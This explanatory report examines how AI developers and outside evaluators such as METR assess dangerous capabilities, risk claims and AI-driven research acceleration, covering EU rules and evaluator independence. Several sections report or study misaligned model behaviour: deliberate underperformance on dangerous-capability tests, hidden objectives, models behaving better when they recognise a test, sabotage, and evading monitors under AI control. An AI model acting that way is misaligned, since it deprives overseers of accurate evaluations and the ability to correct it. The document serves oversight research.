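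Some developers have elicited far less than their models could do. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, but METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more realistic for work where users can easily tell which attempt succeeded, but would be less realistic for making a pathogen, where checking each attempt takes laboratory work.

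Developers of the most advanced models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. To prevent weak elicitation, the Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and it suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The public can judge a developer's elicitation only from what the developer chooses to describe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' descriptions with the Code's requirement. These descriptions can show, for example, that a team allowed five tries per task, but not how hard it worked on the prompts.

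A model can also underperform deliberately. Outside data can show that a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than its other results predict, for example if it leads in general biology but does badly on virology. Such a gap could come from deliberate underperformance, weak elicitation or a real lack of knowledge, and outside data can't show which.

Developers have also claimed that a model was below a danger level even though its scores were high. In 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Its o3 model had matched or beaten experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI said the fourth was becoming too easy. The company didn't explain how those results supported its conclusion, or what result would have led to a different one. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice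 results on weapons-related topics for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that one set of biology questions had become too easy for the test to rule out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not repeat the warning when it reported that its next models were below the threshold on that test.

Developers have a good answer to part of this criticism. Knowing the answers to questions is only one part of making a weapon, so a model might beat experts on a quiz and still be of little use in a laboratory. Developers also have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. But a company can still say in advance which results would change its conclusion. Anthropic now publishes such reference scores for its lower biological threshold, though not for the higher one.

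### Results with and without safeguards

A low score on a dangerous task can also mean that the model refused to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards, because the two results together support different decisions.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reasonable decision |
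|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even with downloadable weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | An online service may be safe if the company protects the weights |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

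The researchers tried this on four models using chemistry questions relevant to weapons. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused. Accuracy was 70–75% for GPT-4o and o1, 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, while the other three models complied with 10–15%.

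If the highest acceptable accuracy were 60%, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release, o1 might be safe as an online service, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with downloadable weights. If the limit were 80%, all four might be safe to release. Bowen and colleagues sensibly present the exercise as an illustration, since the conclusions depend on the chosen limit. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is only two answers, but GPT-4o's much higher rate is harder to attribute to chance.

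In early 2025, few developers published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Anthropic tested a version of Claude that rarely refused requests, but the company did not report how well its safeguards worked. The final text of the EU Code calls for developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. They have to send this comparison to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, but they don't have to publish it in full.

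Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates are useful even when a model can't help anyone build a weapon, because the rates show whether the safeguards will be good enough for the next, more capable model. They are replying to the objection that a single convincing argument should be enough, since it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it can't help anyway. A more practical concern is that a version without safeguards is dangerous if stolen, so a company that builds one for testing has to guard it carefully.

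Both results are lower bounds on the possible harm, because somebody may later find a better prompt or a new jailbreak. A result obtained with safeguards also applies only while the safeguards are running. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", after it found the 11-month gap in its classifiers.

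### Arguing from models that already exist

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing its model with an existing one. It might argue that an earlier model has proved safe, so a new model with no greater abilities should be safe too. Or it might argue that anyone can already download an equally capable model, so releasing another adds little risk. The second argument can be correct even if the existing model is very dangerous.

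The EU Code exempts a developer from some requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. The developer doesn't have to bring in external evaluators to test for that risk before release, or give outsiders free access to test for it afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes together. The developer could show that the largest is safe, then rely on that work for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

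The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported to the AI Office.
- The developer relying on it knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
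- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then be similar enough to the reference model. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. If the developer is uncertain about the comparison, it must leave a wider safety margin.

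These conditions are stricter than a general claim that two models are alike, but a model from before July 2025 can qualify without anyone having fully assessed it. Equal benchmark scores are also weak evidence that two models are alike once a test has become too easy. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should help if developers replace the ones that are too easy.

The developer also judges whether its own model is similar enough, and if it decides in favour, it no longer has to get external tests that might have contradicted that judgement. The AI Office receives the developer's reasons, though, and can ask for more samples of the test results. A regulator that wanted a stronger check could have outsiders run the benchmarks used to show similarity, which would cost much less than a full evaluation.

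The Code applies the argument about availability only to security. A developer doesn't have to follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, whether or not the downloadable one is safe.

OpenAI made a similar argument for releasing gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights it published in August 2025. A company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, or stop them from training away the model's refusals. OpenAI therefore trained the larger model the way an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI also compared it with other open models on biology tests. On most of these tests, at least one existing model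 scored close to it without the special training.

This comparison was stricter for OpenAI's model than for the others, because an attacker could retrain the existing models too. It therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but outsiders can download all the models and repeat much of the work. The comparison does not establish that the existing models were safe. DeepSeek was one of the leading developers of open models at the time, and Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in its report on DeepSeek-V3. Evidence that gpt-oss fell short of "High" even after hostile training is more informative about the absolute level of risk, because it doesn't depend on what other companies had released.

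### A chain of similar models

Both versions of the argument become less reliable when developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and each successor is 10% riskier than the model before it. At every release, the developer can say that the new model is about as safe as the last. After 24 successors, the risk has grown almost tenfold, to about 1 in 1,000. If the developer had to compare every model with the first and stay within 10% of its risk, the second successor would fail, because it is 21% riskier than the first model.

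Several developers can together raise the total risk even when each is right that its own release adds little and that stopping would not make existing models disappear. For example, one company releases an open model, a rival cites it when releasing a slightly stronger one, and the first company then cites the rival's model when releasing its next. Because these small increases add up, a regulator responsible for the whole industry needs a fixed limit on risk as well as comparisons between each new model and those already available.

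The EU Code permits a chain only if a model that used the exemptions can later serve as a reference model. If that model was released after July 2025, it needs a completed full assessment to qualify. Elsewhere, the Code describes the steps a developer may skip as parts of that full assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped them doesn't qualify and that the chain would end after one link. But this isn't explicit in the Code, and a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted omissions is complete.

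A reference model can lose its status, for example if somebody finds that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. Under the Code, developers that relied on it then have six months to find another reference model or complete the work they skipped. They may continue to sell their models in the meantime, unless other rules in the Code forbid it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

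Outsiders can also examine whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument's main premise was that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer support this premise. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

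In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence for this argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if every employee had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

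Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had originally chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

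The miscount changes one answer out of 16, so Anthropic's follow-up may matter more. Anthropic went back only to employees whose answers implied higher risk, so it could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, although METR had only summaries of the conversations. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own randomised trials with programmers, METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affects their work.

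METR found two gaps in the argument besides the survey. An AI that can't fully replace researchers might still greatly speed up research, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it and compare AI's progress in different fields.

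METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is good evidence about capability, because many people use the model and somebody would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a month, three months would pass without one 97% of the time. Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

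METR also accepted Anthropic's claim that the risk would remain very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices. A claim about the whole industry's risk avoids the problem with chains because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the previous model was.

A METR review from March 2026 had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while doubting some of the reasoning. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that Opus 4.6 might act against the interests of the company or its users. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was confident partly because people had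 already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

Anthropic listed a similar weakness among the limits of its argument about misalignment in its August risk report. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. A sudden change would undermine the report's reliance on experience with earlier models.

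Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to accept Anthropic's description of its tests and safeguards. METR also had extensive internal data when it reviewed the August section on automated research.

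### Can tests show that a danger is absent?

Some claims of low risk are claims that a model lacks a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can verify such a claim, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one that has no such objective. They still consider behavioural tests suitable for showing that a model has an ability or for measuring bias, and object only to treating good behaviour in a test as proof that something is absent.

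They also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents on AI, and concluded that many call for evidence that independent evaluators can't get with the access they have. This survey is weaker than their main argument, because they checked only four of the 21 against the original text and used secondary sources for the rest.

A test can fail to prove that something is absent and still make it less likely. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and c the chance that the tests would expose it. If models without a hidden objective always pass, the probability after a clean result is

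h(1 − c) / (1 − hc).

If h, the probability that a model has a hidden objective, is 5% before testing and the tests never expose hidden objectives, a clean result leaves it at 5%. If the tests expose half of them, the probability falls to 2.6%, and if they expose 90%, to 0.5%. The disagreement is therefore about c, the share of hidden objectives that the tests expose. Researchers can estimate c by training models to have hidden objectives and asking other teams to find them. But an objective that arises by accident in training might be harder to find than one planted by researchers.

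Defenders of behavioural tests say AI regulators don't need proof and could accept arguments that a failure is sufficiently unlikely, as aviation regulators do. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI systems fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. This is a reason to distrust precise probabilities for AI, but it doesn't make the test results worthless.

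One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive answers would still raise about ten false alarms for each one it caught. Independent evaluators also rarely have the access to a model's internals that this work requires.

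Critics of the proposal say that probes could be as falsely reassuring as behavioural tests, because a pattern they detect can correlate with deception in an experiment without causing it or appearing in other situations. Seth and Sankarapu accept this danger and would require the results of probes to agree with those of experiments that alter parts of the model and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They say governments should stop asking developers for such strong claims if evaluators can't reliably reproduce that evidence.

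A developer can also try to show that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were misaligned. This approach, called AI control, doesn't require proof that the model has no hidden objective. The developer does have to show that its monitoring and restrictions work against a model trying to evade them, and that staff keep them switched on.

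## The 2026 check on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

In August 2026 Anthropic made a claim about how much AI was speeding up its own research. Testing the models can't settle this claim, so METR spent eleven weeks checking it against the company's internal records and against results for other developers' models.

### The claim and the threshold

Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

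Anthropic's safety policy sets its early-warning threshold at a factor of two. The policy covers AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" it, as quoted in *Autonomy Threat Models*. If that happens in AI research, each model helps build a better one, and capabilities could improve faster than anyone can prepare for.

Anthropic has described the threshold in more than one way. In Cotra's summary of the policy, AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubled pace. Kwa (2026) reports that in the April 2026 system card for the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace. The April wording is stricter because AI has to account for the whole doubling.

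METR also read a private version of the August report, which expressed less certainty than the public one. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from this version to calculate that, by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

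METR has a point. The public sentence may have been true, but it left out a doubt that would have changed how people read it, so it was mildly selective reporting. Trade secrecy is not a convincing excuse for the omission, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review and still let METR publish the doubt in November.

### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic invited METR to do the check while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving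 Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that subject.

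METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It had their benchmark scores, but Anthropic had produced them, so most of the evidence doesn't count as reference data in the strict sense. METR could catch bad inferences from Anthropic's numbers much more easily than errors in the numbers themselves.

One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

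### Measuring the pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9, and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. METR could place these models on the same timeline as public models by using the date on which most Anthropic employees got access to them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

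The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

To see how such an assumption can matter so much, suppose a hypothetical company's best model gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If a point near the top of the scale represents only 60% as much improvement as a point lower down, the second year's gain equals 11.4 of the earlier points and the ratio falls to about 1.1. If it represents 150% as much, the ratio rises to about 2.9. Anthropic's models are also approaching full marks on many of the benchmarks, so the data are thinnest at the top of the scale, which is the part that matters most.

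When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This part of the assessment is the most like a tax authority's use of comparables. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because the first supports an estimate near 1.4 and the second supports one near 1.9. Running old and new models from several companies on fresh, private tasks would help show which is right.

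METR considered other evidence besides the index, including some it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

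Even a 1.9-fold speed-up was more than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring better people or buying more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

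METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. The interviews suggest how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

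AI's 80% share of the increase affects how close Anthropic is to the threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. For AI alone to double the pace at that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace. Under the April wording, Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast as before and still fall short. Cotra's summary requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so the same evidence would put the company almost at the threshold.

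### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, which staff answered with emoji, the average answer for October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In a company survey in March, the median answer was that AI had quadrupled their output.

METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence because of its own experiments. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Some of the slowdown reflected inexperience with the tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. But the programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect, so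 it is hard to put much weight on a poll.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

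METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, so this kind of trial will get harder to run.

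Even accurate answers from staff would not show how fast the company was progressing. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research describes one plain reading of the March figure, under which Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with technical staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic that much.

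### An estimate from published code figures

Outsiders can also try to estimate the speed-up from what a company publishes. In July 2026 Kwa, who works at METR, did this using a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa presented the result as a personal opinion that others at METR disagreed with.

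The simplest version assumes that a researcher's output is

(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, that is 2.83.

Kwa found that the estimate depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work, such as thinking. If code can't replace other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so eight times as much code means that AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive and freed many hours for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the extra code. Over a wide range of assumptions, the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91. This is partly luck, because the effect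 of substitutability nearly cancels out when the increase in code is close to 7.4-fold.

A researcher who produces 2.83 times as much doesn't make the company's models improve 2.83 times as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to

(researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stayed constant and researchers produced 2.83 times as much as before, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.8. To double the pace of progress through AI assistance alone, they would have to produce about 3.5 times as much as before.

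Kwa chose one half for β because it was roughly the median answer from people Kwa had asked, and the result is far more sensitive to this choice than to the one about substitution. Putting other values into the same two formulas gives:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

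The quality of the code is another problem. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, and AI helps less with important code than with routine code, researchers' output has only about doubled and the pace of research has risen by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5. Researchers also write programs they would not have written by hand, some of which are barely useful. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive in the rest of their job, the pace has risen by a factor of about 1.9.

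Kwa's preferred estimate was that researchers produced about 2.5 times as much with AI, which works out to about 1.7 times the pace of research under Greenblatt's formula. That agrees with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", but changing the assumption about how researchers spent their time before AI could put the estimate above or below 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its staff divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

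### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, but METR could state its broadest conclusions freely and tell readers when a finding depended on something it had to leave out. Its list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This argument is serious, because an account of which methods speed up AI research most could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to give warning of. The same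 argument would also suit a company that simply wanted to protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa objects mainly to the timing, because if AI helps to build its successor, oversight would matter most in the months between an advance inside the company and its publication. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and urged Congress to subpoena the company, as the writer Kelsey Piper had suggested.

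The redactions make forecasts the hardest claims to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Testing that forecast would require the details of the bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed. Even full publication might not have settled how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

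Outsiders have had less evidence for checking OpenAI's claims. METR compared the company's November 2026 figures on predicting private code against independent indexes, but no outsider can repeat the measurement. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI, but it was about how the company monitors its AI agents.

### Was the August claim right?

METR's work supports the part of the claim that AI was making Anthropic's research faster. Every published estimate of the change in pace is above 1, but the lowest is only 1.1, and the share due to AI depends on METR's judgement.

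It is uncertain whether the factor was below 2. If the errors in METR's main estimate are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the factor was above 2, not counting the uncertainty from other ways of analysing the benchmarks. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but according to Cotra's summary, the policy refers to the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained. If that rate was 20% above the average, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6. METR also warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025.

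The dates also differ. The August claim described mid-July, while METR's main estimate describes October, after three more months of better models. For July, METR said only that it was "plausible" the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR wrote the assessment, read it alongside the policy and thought the company had apparently crossed the threshold by November.

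METR found that Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, while admitting privately that it might already have. METR didn't find a discrepancy between Anthropic's number and the evidence, because none of the data can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based that declaration on what it expected from future models, so the declaration doesn't settle whether AI had doubled the pace by July.

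## Evaluators' access, independence and right to publish

METR could study Anthropic's research records only because Anthropic invited it to. An outside evaluator of AI usually has to negotiate for a company's records and for the right to report its findings, whereas a tax authority can require a company to hand its records over. These negotiations affect an evaluator's access, independence and freedom to publish. Access is the evidence an evaluator can examine, such as internal documents, staff and the model itself. Independence means having no ties to the developer, such as fees, shares or close friendships, that would give the evaluator a reason to please it. Freedom to publish means the evaluator can report its findings without the developer's approval.

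### Having one without the others

Several organisations that tested Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, were independent and free to publish but didn't have full access. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some of their prompts or the service passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of a set of tasks and Opus 4.8 would solve 60%, and the service sends 30% of the tasks to Opus. The tester will measure 74%, and can't work back to 80% without knowing how many tasks went to Opus. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Some testers also held back their private questions because of Anthropic's new policy on keeping customers' data.

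Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has access but isn't independent, because its members work for Anthropic. In 2025 the team reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That review can't count as outside evidence, however honest it is. METR used a draft of the team's review, among other internal material, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

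Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment. They were outsiders, but they saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they need its cooperation to test a model before release. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Government testers may also come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The risk of political pressure was already a reason for some caution about CAISI's findings on Chinese models, and it would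 also apply to findings on American companies that the White House wanted to help or punish.

### The terms METR has worked under

METR discloses the terms of its work in its reports, so readers can compare them.

| Published | METR's work | Main evidence | What the developer could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models and non-public documents | Which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
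| 1 September 2026 | Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could review and edit the text |
| 20 October 2026 | Review of the misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| 5 November 2026 | Assessment of research acceleration | Internal records and interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |
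| 9 November 2026 | Summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the text |

For the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the time the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to edit it.

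In the system card, Anthropic then wrote that "external testing" by METR had "produced findings consistent with" its own view of how much the model could speed up research. METR had based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, so the two were likely to agree even if some of Anthropic's figures were wrong. METR's few tests are independent evidence, unlike the 212 scores, but readers would naturally take Anthropic's statement to mean that METR had independently confirmed its view.

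A company's right to veto reviews can mislead readers even if the company never changes a word. Suppose evaluators write 20 reviews, ten of them critical, and companies veto four of the critical ones. Readers will see 16 reviews, six of them critical, and will think that 38% are critical when the true figure is 50%. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions stayed the same, although they made minor changes after feedback from the company. That is reassuring about this review, but readers could not have seen a similar statement in a vetoed review because it would not have been published.

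The terms of the November acceleration assessment were better for readers because they let METR say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It had been able to describe some redactions before. METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had left out of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including details of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

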